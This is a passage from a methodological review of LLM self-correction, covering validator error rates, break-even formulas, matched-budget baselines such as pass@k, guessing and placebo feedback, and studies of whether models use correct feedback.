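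Some evidence also suggests that stronger models' errors are harder to repair. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, a 2026 paper, reports that a DeepSeek model corrected 20% of its errors in the first round and then stopped improving. At that rate, it would have reached 49% by the third round, provided that no corrected answer became wrong again. GPT-3.5 and a Claude model kept improving and reached 68% and 61% by then. The paper suggests that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's, and most of the rest were mistakes in setting up the problem or in its logic. If this holds generally, repair rates measured on an old model will overstate the ceiling for a new one.

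The repair rate can also rise from round to round. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tested five models on questions with four options and told them only whether their first answer was right. A model that then guesses among the other three options will repair a third of its errors. If it keeps track of every rejected option, it will repair half of the remaining errors in the second round and all of them in the third. On multiple-choice tests, the repair rate means little unless compared with these guessing rates.

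Small samples also make the repair rate hard to estimate. In an oracle run, the number of repairs equals the rise in score, because the run cannot lose a correct answer. Reitich points out that GPT-4's rise from 191 to 195 correct answers on 200 GSM8K questions, in Huang and colleagues' run with labels, must therefore consist of exactly four repairs. Without labels, its score fell from 191 to 183 after one round, which could mean anything from no repairs and eight losses to nine repairs and 17 losses. Even with labels, though, four repairs out of nine errors is a weak basis for extrapolation, because the 95% interval for the repair rate runs from roughly 19% to 73%.

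### Adding an imperfect validator

A real validator rejects some correct drafts and accepts some wrong ones. Besides the initial accuracy *a* and the repair rate *r*, three more quantities describe what happens:

- *s* is the share of correct drafts that the validator accepts.
- *f* is the share of wrong drafts that it accepts.
- *k* is the share of rejected correct drafts that are still correct after revision.

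Accepted drafts stay as they are. A correct draft therefore survives the round if the validator accepts it, or if the validator rejects it and the reviser keeps the answer anyway. A wrong draft becomes correct only if the validator rejects it and the reviser repairs it. This gives

accuracy after one round = *a* × [*s* + (1 − *s*) × *k*] + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *f*) × *r*

This example uses 1,000 questions, with *a* = 0.76 and *r* = 0.19 as before, and *s* = 0.9, *f* = 0.4 and *k* = 0.8. Of the 760 correct drafts, the validator rejects 76, and the reviser spoils about 15 of those. Of the 240 wrong drafts, the validator rejects 144, and the reviser repairs about 27. Accuracy rises from 76% to 77.2%. An oracle would raise it to 80.6%, so this validator achieves only about a quarter of the possible gain, even though it accepts 90% of correct drafts and rejects 60% of wrong ones.

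The loop breaks even when repairs equal losses. It improves accuracy only if

(1 − *a*) × (1 − *f*) × *r* > *a* × (1 − *s*) × (1 − *k*)

Rearranging puts everything about the validator on one side:

(1 − *f*) / (1 − *s*) > [*a* / (1 − *a*)] × [(1 − *k*) / *r*]

The left side is how many times more often the validator rejects a wrong draft than a correct one. In the example this ratio is 6, and the loop needs only 3.3. If the model started at 95% accuracy instead of 76% and nothing else changed, the loop would need a ratio of 20, and this validator would lower accuracy to 93.7%. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) notes that this effect is especially relevant for reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly.

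Sometimes no repair rate is high enough to offset the correct answers that a second attempt spoils. Reitich also ran the arithmetic experiment with the models' roles reversed, giving Mistral's worked solutions to Llama 3.2 on 500 problems. With no validator, every answer went through the second attempt. Llama 3.2 corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 of its 419 correct ones, and accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. Even if it had corrected all 81, accuracy would still have fallen.

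More rounds help less than one might hope. Suppose that the loop ends when the validator accepts a draft, and that each verdict is independent of the earlier ones. Let *C* be the chance that a question ends with a correct answer if its current draft is correct, and *W* the same chance if the draft is wrong. Then

*C* = *s* + (1 − *s*) × [*k* × *C* + (1 − *k*) × *W*]

*W* = (1 − *f*) × [*r* × *C* + (1 − *r*) × *W*]

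In the example, *C* is 0.983 and *W* is 0.218. Over repeated rounds, accuracy therefore levels off at 0.76 × 0.983 + 0.24 × 0.218, or 79.9%, which the oracle exceeds in a single round.

The validator's two kinds of mistake have different effects in a long loop. When it accepts a wrong draft, that draft is final. If *f* were zero, both *C* and *W* would equal 1, and the loop would still reach 100% eventually, assuming a constant repair rate. Wrongly rejecting a correct draft would then only add rounds, because the reviser could find the answer again.

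The formula's result is accurate only if its inputs are, and *k* is easy to get wrong. It is the retention rate for correct drafts that the validator has rejected, which may be much lower than the rate under a neutral request to check the answer. It also depends on what else the prompt contains. When Llama 3.2 revised 357 of its own programs that had already passed their tests, it broke 28 of them. When Reitich added material written by Mistral to the same prompt, Llama broke 100. An oracle run measures the repair rate on all wrong drafts, so that rate may not apply to a real validator, which may mostly catch errors that are easy to repair, or mostly miss them.

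### Experiments that vary the validator

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment*, made a perfect validator worse by degrees. They tested the model Vicuna-7B on BBQ, a set of questions about social bias with three options each. They used the answer key to produce a correct comment on each first answer, then replaced it with an incorrect comment with a probability of 0, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Final accuracy fell in an almost perfectly straight line. (With entirely correct comments, extra rounds helped up to the third.)

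Randomly replacing perfect comments with wrong ones should change the expected score linearly with the replacement rate, whatever the model does. At a 25% rate, three-quarters of the questions get the same treatment as in the run with perfect comments, and the rest as in the run where every comment is wrong. The expected score is a weighted average of those two runs' scores, so testing the rates in between adds little.

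The formula gives the same result. If a program flips each verdict with probability *p*, then *s* is 1 − *p* and *f* is *p*. With the other values from the example, accuracy falls by about two percentage points for each 0.1 increase in *p*, and the loop stops helping at *p* = 0.23. For a model that starts at 95% accuracy, it stops helping at *p* = 0.05. A real validator's mistakes are not random and probably cluster on hard questions, so a validator with 77% correct verdicts could do better or worse than this calculation suggests.

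Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2024), in *Small Language Models Need Strong Verifiers to Self-Correct Reasoning*, compared real validators with an oracle. They trained small models to revise wrong solutions and allowed one round of revision. Gemma-7B scored 36.3% on GSM8K before revision. Its score rose to 36.7% with a validator trained from the same model, 42.5% with GPT-4 as the validator, and 47.4% with an oracle. The gain with GPT-4 was just over half of the gain with the oracle, while the small model's own validator added almost nothing.

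They conclude that the validator limits self-correction more than the reviser does, which is true of the trained reviser. Before this training, Gemma-7B gained only 1.4 points even with an oracle, so a perfect validator would have added very little. An oracle score is a ceiling only for the reviser it was measured with, and a better reviser raises it.

The published figures also let us estimate the terms of the formula. GPT-4 rejected 63.4% of Gemma-7B's drafts, and 17.1% of the rejected drafts ended up correct, which is 10.8% of all questions. Since final accuracy was 42.5%, the remaining 31.7 percentage points must come from correct drafts that GPT-4 accepted. It therefore accepted about 87% of the correct drafts and rejected about 92% of the wrong ones.

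With the oracle, the reviser repaired 17.4% of wrong drafts. If it also repaired 17.4% of the wrong drafts that GPT-4 rejected, then only about 13% of the correct drafts that GPT-4 rejected were still correct after revision. The figure for LLaMA-2-13B, the other model in the study, is about 32%. Both are far below the 80% in the worked example, probably because the revisers were trained only on wrong solutions and so learned to find an error in anything they received. With *k* at 0.2 instead of 0.8, the validator in the worked example would lower accuracy from 76% to 72.7%.

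Zhang and colleagues tried more validators on a LLaMA-2-13B model fine-tuned on its own correct solutions. The model started at 42.7% on GSM8K. The F1 score in the table combines the share of errors a validator catches with the share of its rejections that are right.

| Validator | F1 score of its verdicts | Accuracy after one round (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from the same model | 47.3 | 42.8 | +0.1 |
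| GPT-3.5 | 59.7 | 31.5 | −11.2 |
| GPT-3.5, ten verdicts combined | 63.6 | 38.1 | −4.6 |
| GPT-4 | 89.2 | 46.3 | +3.6 |
| Oracle | 100.0 | 51.4 | +8.7 |

GPT-3.5 had a higher F1 score than the small model's own validator but did far more damage. The small validator rejected a draft only when its confidence passed a threshold, which Zhang and colleagues had chosen to maximise final accuracy on separate questions. This probably led it to accept most correct answers. An F1 score does not separate the two kinds of mistake, so it cannot show whether a validator is above the break-even point, and papers should report *s* and *f* separately.

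Wrongly accepted answers are the main concern in Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. Resampling has no reviser. The generator writes fresh answers until the validator accepts one. If the validator never rejects a correct answer, the chance that the accepted answer is correct is

*a* / [*a* + (1 − *a*) × *f*]

where *a* is now the generator's chance of answering that particular question correctly. With *f* = 0.4, this is 89% for a question that the generator gets right 76% of the time, but only 22% for one that it gets right 10% of the time. Further attempts don't change these figures. They only make it more likely that the validator accepts something.

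Stroebl and colleagues tested models on two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP, using the original tests as the validator and much larger sets of tests to check the accepted programs. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger sets. Some did this so often that, even with unlimited attempts, they could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

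The share of accepted programs that were wrong also rose with the number of attempts. Models solved the easy problems within a few tries, so later attempts went mostly to hard problems, where a program that passed was more likely to be wrong. The same effect makes an average repair rate misleading.

They also calculated when to give up. Suppose a correct program is worth 1, a wrong one that passes is worth −4, and no answer is worth 0. Another attempt is worthwhile only if a program that passes has more than an 80% chance of being correct. For all four models in this test, the best limit was five attempts or fewer, even if computing cost nothing.

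Stroebl and colleagues could see these failures only because they graded the programs with more tests than the validator used. If an oracle loop uses the same weak tests to decide when to stop and to grade the result, it counts every wrongly accepted program as a success. Its measured accuracy can then keep rising towards 100% while the share of programs that work levels off.

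## Baselines with the same oracle and the same budget

An oracle loop gets several attempts at each question and stops at the first correct one, so the fact that it beats a single draft shows very little about revision. If one condition in an experiment uses ground truth, the baseline needs the same access to ground truth and as many model calls or tokens.

Several baselines meet this rule, and each answers a different question.

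| Baseline | How it works | What a loop shows by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing with elimination | Picks at random among the options that the oracle has not yet rejected | The model chooses new answers better than chance |
| Fresh sampling | The generator starts again from scratch each time, and the oracle picks out a correct answer if there is one | Seeing the failed draft and the feedback helps |
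| Retry after "wrong" | The reviser learns only that its draft failed | The rest of the message helps |
| Placebo or shuffled feedback | The reviser gets a message of the same form without the relevant content | The content helps, and not just the length or format |
| Majority vote | The generator answers several times, and the most common answer wins | The loop is worth its cost when neither arm has an oracle |

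### Guessing by elimination

CommonSenseQA has five options per question. GPT-3.5's first answers were 75.8% correct, so an oracle would reject the other 24.2%. Guessing among the four remaining options will fix a quarter of these errors on the first retry. On the second retry, three options remain, so guessing will fix a third of the remaining errors. This leaves half of the original errors (3/4 × 2/3) and raises accuracy to 87.9%. In general, with *m* options and *t* retries, a guesser who never repeats an option fixes *t* / (*m* − 1) of the errors.

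Huang and colleagues included this baseline in the first version of their paper but dropped it from the final one. GPT-3.5 scored 89.7% with the oracle, only 1.8 points more than the guesser. GPT-4 started at 82.0% and reached 85.5%, while guessing would have produced 91.0%. (Their printed formula, *x* + (1 − *x*) / (5 − *k*), gives these figures only if *k* is the number of the coming retry. The text defines it as the number of the last round, which would give 85.5% for GPT-3.5's guesser.)

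GPT-3.5 had about 295 wrong answers and fixed about 170. A guesser would fix about 148, give or take 9, so GPT-3.5 probably did beat chance. GPT-4 had 36 wrong answers in its smaller sample and fixed seven, while a guesser would fix 18.

The random guesser had to change its answer each time, but GPT-4 could keep an answer that the oracle had already rejected, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 knew less than the guesser. If a program blocked rejected options, the comparison would test how well GPT-4 chooses among the rest.

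The guesser should also have the same memory as the reviser. If the reviser sees only its latest draft, the guesser should avoid only its latest answer and may return to an earlier one. This guesser fixes 44% of the errors in two retries instead of 50%, for an accuracy of 86.4% with GPT-3.5 and 89.9% with GPT-4.

### Fresh sampling and pass@k

Guessing doesn't work on tasks with free-form answers, so the natural baseline for them is fresh sampling. The generator answers the same question *k* times without seeing its earlier attempts, and the question counts as solved if at least one answer is correct. The probability of solving a question this way is called pass@k. A loop that writes one draft and up to two revisions produces at most three answers, so its score should be compared with pass@3.

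Drawing exactly *k* answers per question gives a noisy estimate. The usual method, from OpenAI's 2021 work on code generation, is to draw a larger number *n*, count the correct answers *c*, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The fraction is the share of possible groups of *k* answers that contain no correct one. Suppose that two of ten answers are correct and *k* is 3. There are 120 ways to choose three answers from ten and 56 ways to choose three from the eight wrong ones. The estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 53.3%.

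Treating the observed 20% as the true success rate gives 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8%. On average, this method underestimates the true value, because of the same convexity that makes an average repair rate misleading.

The calculation must also be done question by question. A model with 50% accuracy has a pass@10 of 50% if it always solves the same half of the questions, but 99.9% if every attempt at every question has an independent 50% chance of success.

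With a single retry, the comparison between revision and sampling comes down to two rates. One is the repair rate. The other is the chance that a fresh answer is correct when the first one was wrong, which is

(pass@2 − pass@1) / (1 − pass@1)

If pass@1 is 76% and pass@2 is 82%, a fresh second answer fixes 25% of the first answer's errors. GPT-3.5's labelled run on GSM8K implied a repair rate of about 19% per round, if all its errors were equally repairable. That rate would be poor if fresh answers fixed 25% of the same errors, but good if they fixed 10%.

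Fresh sampling needs some randomness in the model's output. At a temperature of zero, the output is close to deterministic, so a model given the same prompt ten times returns much the same answer each time. Researchers should therefore tune the baseline's temperature as carefully as they tune the revision prompt.

### Many guesses and a reliable checker

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) compared feedback with fresh sampling on tasks where a program can check any answer exactly. In the Game of 24, GPT-4 had to combine four numbers into an expression equal to 24. In graph colouring, it had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points had the same colour. It also had to plan how to rearrange stacks of blocks in Blocksworld and in Mystery Blocksworld, a version with obscured names.

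The experiments used 100 problems of each kind. The feedback loops ran for up to 15 rounds, and each prompt included all earlier attempts and their feedback. For fresh sampling, GPT-4 received the original prompt each time, and the same checker tested whether any answer was correct.

| Method | Game of 24 (%) | Graph colouring (%) | Blocksworld (%) | Mystery Blocksworld (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
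| Single draft | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-4 as its own validator | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Checker: "wrong" only | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Checker: first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Checker: all errors | – | 34 | 83 | 6 |
| Checker: 15 fresh samples | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| Checker: 25 fresh samples | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |
| Majority vote of 15, no checker | 6 | 14 | 42 | 4 |

Next to a single draft, the feedback looks very powerful. On the Game of 24, accuracy rose from 5% to 38% when GPT-4 learned what its failed expression actually equalled. But 15 fresh samples reached 28% with no feedback at all, and 25 reached 42%. On graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, 15 fresh samples did about as well as any kind of feedback. (With 100 problems, gaps of less than ten points could easily be chance.)

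Blocksworld is the exception. GPT-4 reached 87% with feedback about the first error, compared with 72% from 25 fresh samples. It reached only 60% when told just that its answer was wrong, so the gain came from the information about what had failed, such as an action that the rules did not allow at that point. Stechly and colleagues stress that the level of feedback mattered little, which fairly describes three of their four tasks.

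The bottom row shows how much the checker contributed. With 15 samples, GPT-4 scored 28% on the Game of 24 using the checker but only 6% using a majority vote. A correct expression was often among its attempts but was rarely the most common one.

An earlier experiment by the same group lacked this baseline. Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, also tested GPT-4 on Blocksworld. Accuracy was 40% with no feedback, 74% when the checker reported only whether the plan was correct, and 86% when it also described the first error. The arm without feedback had only one attempt, so the rise from 40% to 74% mixes the effect of feedback with that of extra attempts. Comparing 74% with 86% is fairer because both arms had the same checker and the same limit of 15 attempts, but this is a difference of six problems out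 of 50.

### Code repair at equal budget

For programming tasks, unit tests can stop both a revision loop and a sampling run. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, used them this way with Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The model wrote several initial programs. If none passed the tests, it explained what was wrong with each one and wrote one or more repairs. The baseline was pass@k, with *k* equal to the total number of initial programs and repairs.

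The pass rate depended on how the loop divided its budget between initial programs and repairs. On APPS, a set of programming problems that range from introductory to competition level, GPT-4 did best with many initial programs. Ten initial programs with one repair each gave a pass rate 1.05 times that of 20 fresh programs, while two initial programs with ten repairs each gave 0.97 times the pass rate of 22 fresh programs. Olausson and colleagues suggest that a larger set of initial programs is more likely to include one that is nearly right.

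GPT-4's best repair configuration on APPS beat the baseline by 8% in relative terms, while GPT-3.5 mostly matched its baseline or fell behind it. The team found it hard to predict when repair would beat the baseline. Models succeed at repair more often on easy problems, but they also succeed more often at writing those programs from scratch.

When GPT-4 wrote the explanations for GPT-3.5, the share of repairs that passed the tests rose from 4.7% to 11.5% on APPS. With these explanations, GPT-3.5 beat both fresh sampling and its own self-repair at every budget. This is good evidence that weak explanations had limited self-repair. It is less useful for deciding how to spend money, because GPT-4 was a stronger and more expensive model. Anyone who can pay for GPT-4's explanations can also pay for it to write the program, so the comparison should include that option.

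Human feedback also helped GPT-4. Sixteen people, nearly all graduate students, commented on 40 of its failed programs, two people to each program. GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs for each comment, and 52.6% of them passed, compared with 33.3% when it used its own comments. In a manual review, 32 of GPT-4's 80 comments were judged obviously inaccurate, compared with seven of the 80 human comments.

The two arms had the same number of repairs but not the same resources for writing feedback. The participants saw two of GPT-4's explanations before writing their own and could run the code, and nobody recorded how long they took. The result shows that GPT-4 could make use of better feedback than it wrote for itself, but not that human feedback is worth the extra resources.

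Model-written comments can be more useful than human ones. Banerjee, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers*, had models look for lies in messages between players of the board game Diplomacy. GPT-3 made the first guesses, either GPT-4 or an expert player commented on them without knowing the truth, and GPT-4 revised them. Revisions based on GPT-4's comments had an F1 score for lies 29% higher than those based on the best expert's comments. But GPT-4's comments were also five to eight times as long as the human ones, which may have helped by giving room for a second analysis of the conversation. A comparison that doesn't control for length cannot separate this effect from better criticism.

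### Placebo and shuffled feedback

A retry after a bare "wrong" controls for the verdict, but not for a detailed message's greater length and specificity, or for the longer reasoning it may prompt. A placebo keeps these features and removes the useful information. *Form, Not Content?* (2026), on code repair by small models, defines a placebo as a control that keeps the planned structure of the feedback but either removes the information about the error or assigns it to the wrong task.

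For example, in Valerie's problem, the model gave the mother's income as the family's total. Real feedback would be that the question asks what all three people earn. A neutral placebo of similar length might be a reminder to check that the final answer follows from the earlier steps. Shuffled feedback would be a real comment on some other draft, such as "The answer covers 15 days of yogurt instead of 30."

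Shuffled feedback closely matches real feedback in style and length, but a reviser that follows a comment written for another problem may do worse than one that gets no feedback. The gap between real and shuffled feedback therefore includes both the benefit of the right message and the harm of the wrong one. Adding an arm that receives only "wrong" separates the two. If real feedback scores 60%, shuffled feedback 45% and "wrong" alone 58%, the harm accounts for 13 of the 15 points between real and shuffled feedback.

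Shuffling within a task avoids some of this confusion because the message stays on topic. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) gives a careful example. A model writes inputs meant to expose software faults, and the real feedback lists the faults each earlier input detected, labeled with meaningless identifiers. The placebo has the same template, number of rounds and number of detected faults, but a program assigns the inputs and identifiers at random. Both arms use the same number of calls. A second analysis keeps equal numbers of valid inputs from each arm, since the real-feedback arm could otherwise detect more faults just by producing more inputs that run.

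*Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) applies a similar control to code repair, comparing real and placebo feedback on the same faulty code. It also treats repeated sampling at a matched budget as the correct practical baseline, and notes that earlier studies found sampling can beat repair. A placebo does not replace that baseline, because real feedback may beat a placebo and still lose to fresh sampling if showing the model its failed draft hurts more than the feedback helps.

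*Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026) shows, in a setting other than answer revision, how much a random control can change a conclusion. In its experiment, a language model could edit a prediction model and choose which items to measure next, with a fixed number of measurements. When the language model controlled both, it did no better than random edits, with a difference in ranking score of −0.008 (95% interval −0.034 to 0.018). It also showed no detectable advantage over a version that called the language model only once. But when a program chose the measurements at random, the language model's edits beat making no edits by 0.043 (0.027 to 0.059). The edits were therefore useful on their own, which the test of the whole system had not shown.

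### Majority votes and debates

When the self-correction loop has no access to ground truth, the baseline should not have it either. The standard baseline is a majority vote over sampled answers, known as self-consistency. It uses as much compute as a loop that generates the same number of answers, and often less, because its prompts stay short.

Huang and colleagues compared multi-agent debate with a majority vote over the same number of independent responses. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and respond again. With nine responses in total, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K and the majority vote scored 88.2%. Part of debate's gain over a single answer came from having several answers to choose from.

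A majority vote is not a fair baseline for an oracle loop. The vote can be right only if at least one sample is right, so pass@k on the same samples is always at least as high as the vote's accuracy, and it can be far higher. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. Ten samples will include the correct answer 89% of the time, but the vote will usually pick the wrong one.

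### Thought-ICS and the missing baseline

The difference matters for Thought-ICS, Samanta and colleagues' method of having models go back to their first faulty step. The first version of the paper, from February 2026, lists the results alongside those of a majority vote over ten samples and of Token-ICS, the version for ordinary running text. The selected rows below cover 100 problems each.

| Model and benchmark | First draft (%) | Vote of ten, no oracle (%) | Token-ICS, oracle (%) | Thought-ICS, oracle (%) |
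|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, AIME | 21 | 20 | 22 | 72 |
| LLaMA-70B, AIME | 39 | 52 | 47 | 54 |
| LLaMA-3B, AIME | 7 | 28 | 7 | 12 |
| LLaMA-3B, GPQA | 20 | 23 | 22 | 63 |
| Qwen-32B, CommonSenseQA | 89 | 92 | 96 | 96 |

The paper clearly labels the vote as a baseline without verification. But a reader who sees GPT-OSS-20B score 72% with Thought-ICS and 20% with the vote may credit the whole gap to the method, although only Thought-ICS had the answer key. The vote's score is a minimum for the missing baseline, pass@10, in which an oracle chooses among the same ten samples. On AIME, a mathematics competition, LLaMA-3B's vote scored 28%, so its pass@10 is at least 28%, more than twice what Thought-ICS scored with its oracle. For GPT-OSS-20B, the minimum is only 20%, and the true pass@10 could be below or above 72%.

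Neither the February version nor a revision from December 2026 includes a baseline that samples fresh answers and filters them with the oracle. The experiments therefore show that going back to a step works better than going back to a point in running text, but they don't show whether either works better than starting again.

The revised paper contains some indirect evidence that restarting from the right step matters. Three stronger models judged where the first error was, and corrections were 2.7 times as likely when the model restarted from error-free reasoning as when an error remained. But a model may also locate its errors more easily on problems it finds easier to solve, so the ratio could overstate the benefit of restarting from the right step.

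The multiple-choice results need the guessing check as well. GPQA has four options, so a guesser with elimination reaches 100% after three retries. Even one that forgot every earlier attempt and picked any of the four options each time would fix 94% of the errors in ten retries. The best GPQA score for Thought-ICS in the February table is 79%. Guessing is not a concern on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so the gains there are better evidence that the models found new solutions. (The overall range of improvement fell from 20–40% to 15–31% between the two versions, so the individual scores above may have changed too.)

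### Counting cost when loops stop early

A limit on the number of rounds is a poor measure of cost, because an oracle loop stops as soon as it succeeds. Each round includes only the questions that are still wrong, so the average number of answers per question is

1 + (1 − Acc₀) + (1 − Acc₁) + …

with one term for each permitted revision. In Huang and colleagues' labelled run on GSM8K, GPT-3.5 got 24.1% of the questions wrong at first and probably about 19% after one round. It therefore wrote about 1.4 answers per question, although the limit was three. Every revision also required a separate call to review the previous answer, which makes the average about 1.9 calls, with a maximum of five.

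This leaves at least two reasonable baselines for the same loop. Pass@3 matches the number of answers, and pass@5 matches the number of calls. Neither is exact, since a review may be much shorter or longer than an answer. With either baseline, fresh sampling must also be allowed to stop at its first correct answer. Otherwise, the revision loop is credited with a saving that comes from the oracle.

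Questions that the loop never solves can account for most of the attempts. When the feedback said only whether a plan was correct, Valmeekam and colleagues' loop generated an average of 5.38 plans per problem and failed on 26% of the problems. If each failure used all 15 attempts, failures accounted for about 72% of the plans, and solved problems needed only about two plans each. Lowering the limit would have saved a lot of computing and probably lost few solutions. In the same experiment, feedback about the first error raised accuracy and reduced the average to 4.18 plans.

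Comparing methods by number of calls ignores the growth of the prompt. If the original prompt has 500 tokens and each failed attempt, with its feedback, adds 100, a loop that keeps the full history reads 18,000 tokens over 15 rounds, while 25 fresh samples read only 12,500. This is why Stechly and colleagues thought it reasonable to give fresh sampling more attempts. But the model must then write 25 answers instead of 15, and providers usually charge more for output than for input. Many also discount repeated input, which favours the loop. Papers should report input and output tokens separately so that readers can apply their own prices.

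Olausson and colleagues plot the pass rate against the average number of tokens generated, a measure they call pass@t, so they don't have to choose a single budget. This measure includes the tokens spent on explanations, which a count of programs leaves out. They calculated it first with a batched method, in which the model writes all the initial programs at once and then, if none passes, all the repairs. They also tried a sequential method, in which the model writes one program, tries to repair it, and starts another only after using up its repair attempts. The main trends held with both methods, but repair did somewhat worse with the sequential one, especially where the model already solved most problems without repair.

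The average compute an oracle loop uses is also a poor guide to what it would use in deployment. Without labels, Huang and colleagues' two-round loop made all five calls for every question, over two and a half times as many as the labelled run averaged on GSM8K.

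## Testing whether models act on correct feedback

A reviser can fail to use an oracle's feedback even when the feedback is correct. The reviser has to understand the message, change the part it concerns and leave the rest alone. Suppose the oracle in Valerie's problem explains that the question asks what all three people earn. The reviser might repeat $30,000 anyway, or add Valerie's income and forget her brother's. It might also include everyone but miscalculate the mother's income, which it had right before. All three answers would be marked wrong, so accuracy alone can't show which failure occurred.

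### Measuring repair, damage and repetition

A direct test gives every reviser the same saved set of wrong drafts, so differences between revisers cannot come from the quality of their first attempts. A program or a person verifies the feedback before the reviser sees it. After each round, the researchers record how many reported errors the reviser repaired, how many correct parts it damaged, and whether it returned an earlier draft unchanged.

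Choi and colleagues measured repair and damage this way on ZebraLogic, a set of grid-based logic puzzles. In a hypothetical 20-cell grid, 12 cells are correct and the feedback reports four of the eight wrong ones. After revision, 11 of the 12 correct cells are still correct (92% preserved), three of the four reported errors are fixed (75% of the feedback accepted), and one of the four unreported errors is fixed (25%). A score that counts only fully correct grids would be zero before and after revision.

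These measures belong together. A reviser that returned every draft unchanged would preserve 100% of the correct cells.

### Feedback Friction

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang and colleagues tested five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, on nine tasks. Seven were existing benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge, and two were sets of computer-generated multiplication problems. The feedback loop ran for up to ten rounds and stopped at the first correct answer. Each new prompt contained all earlier answers and the feedback on them.

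The feedback took three forms. The simplest was a statement that the answer was wrong. For the second, the model being tested saw the correct answer and any available worked solution, then wrote an explanation of its own mistake. For the third, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the explanation from the same information. A program masked the final answer in both kinds of explanation.

With GPT-4.1 mini's explanations, the three Llama models finished 27 to 33 percentage points higher on AIME than with only the verdict, and 7 to 13 points higher on GPQA. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 27 points is eight problems. Llama 4 Maverick did best of the three, with 73.3% on AIME and 96.5% on GPQA.

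Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds, after which accuracy levelled off. Both versions of Claude became almost perfect at ordinary five-digit multiplication, while no model exceeded 20% accuracy on the same kind of problem in base 16.

The GPQA result is less impressive than it looks, because guessing by elimination would score 100% by the fourth attempt. Maverick still missed 3.5% of questions after ten rounds, so on those it must have repeated rejected options or failed to give a readable answer.

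### What "target accuracy" assumes

Jiang and colleagues compare each curve with a target accuracy, which they define as the accuracy of an ideal model that incorporated all the feedback. On AIME, even the best models finished 15–25% below it, and on GPQA 3–8%. The paper gives no formula for the target, but it links the target to a classification of the remaining errors and notes that flawed feedback lowers it. The calculation was therefore probably

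target accuracy = *A* + (1 − *A*) × *ρ*

where *A* is the final accuracy and *ρ* is the share of the remaining errors that the classification blames on the model's failure to use the feedback. If a model finishes at 80% and *ρ* is 62.8%, its target is 92.6%.

If this reconstruction is right, the gap between a model and its target is always (1 − *A*) × *ρ*. Every model with at least one such error must then finish below its target, so the gap is only the classification expressed in percentage points, not separate evidence of resistance.

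The target also assumes that a model that follows correct feedback will reach the correct answer. In the base-16 problems, the feedback showed the intermediate products and hid only the final sum. A model could accept every product and still add them incorrectly, because base-16 addition is itself hard for it.

### Did the models resist the feedback?

OpenAI's o4-mini read the exchanges behind the errors that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking, left uncorrected on four datasets. It attributed each error to resistance to the feedback, poor feedback or something else.

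| Dataset | Errors attributed to resistance: Claude 3.7 (%) | Errors attributed to resistance: with extended thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 64.6 | 62.8 |
| TriviaQA | 72.4 | 71.7 |
| GPQA | 100.0 | 85.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The highest percentages probably rest on very few errors. The 85.7% on GPQA, with the other 14.3% attributed to feedback, would match six errors out of seven.

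Two people checked 50 errors from each task and agreed with o4-mini 96% of the time and with GPT-4.1 mini 78% of the time. This is reassuring, but agreement is easier when one label dominates, and o4-mini labeled every AIME error "resistance". The prompt also included only the first five rounds, and a transcript rarely shows whether a model ignored a comment or tried to follow it and failed.

One of the paper's examples of resistance is doubtful. The question was which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution (the Green Revolution), and Llama 4 Scout answered wheat. The feedback was to look for the crop that came first, with no reason to reject wheat, and the model kept its answer. But histories of the Green Revolution usually begin with Norman Borlaug's wheat breeding in Mexico in the 1940s. The answer key may well be wrong, and the model had no good reason to change its answer.

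In a more convincing example, Scout had to find the probability that a random point in a rectangle is closer to the centre than to any corner. It treated the points closer to the centre as a smaller rectangle with sides half as long, and answered 1/4 instead of 1/2. The feedback correctly explained that the boundaries are generally slanted lines. Scout wrote that it had changed its understanding and described the slanted boundaries, but it used a square in its next attempt and answered 1/4 again. Across all models and tasks, more than 95% of replies included a claim to understand the feedback, so asking a model whether it has understood is not a useful test.

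Forcing the models to vary their answers helped a little. Raising the sampling temperature by 0.15 each round made the answers more varied but barely improved the scores. Jiang and colleagues then drew 25 answers per round, discarded those the oracle had already rejected and picked one of the rest at random. Both Llama 4 models improved but stayed below their targets. GPQA is multiple-choice, so ruling out rejected options should have been enough to find the correct answer. All 25 samples must therefore sometimes have lacked a new, readable option.

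The abstract rules out overconfidence as a cause of poor feedback uptake, but one of the paper's analyses suggests a connection. When 50 samples nearly all gave the same answer, feedback fixed almost none of the errors. When the samples disagreed widely, it fixed 40–80%. But the team took these samples after giving the feedback, so the lack of variety may be a result of poor uptake rather than its cause. The models rarely all failed on the same question. At least one of the three Llama models failed on 141 of the five-digit multiplications, but all three failed on only one.

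### Complete reports of every violation

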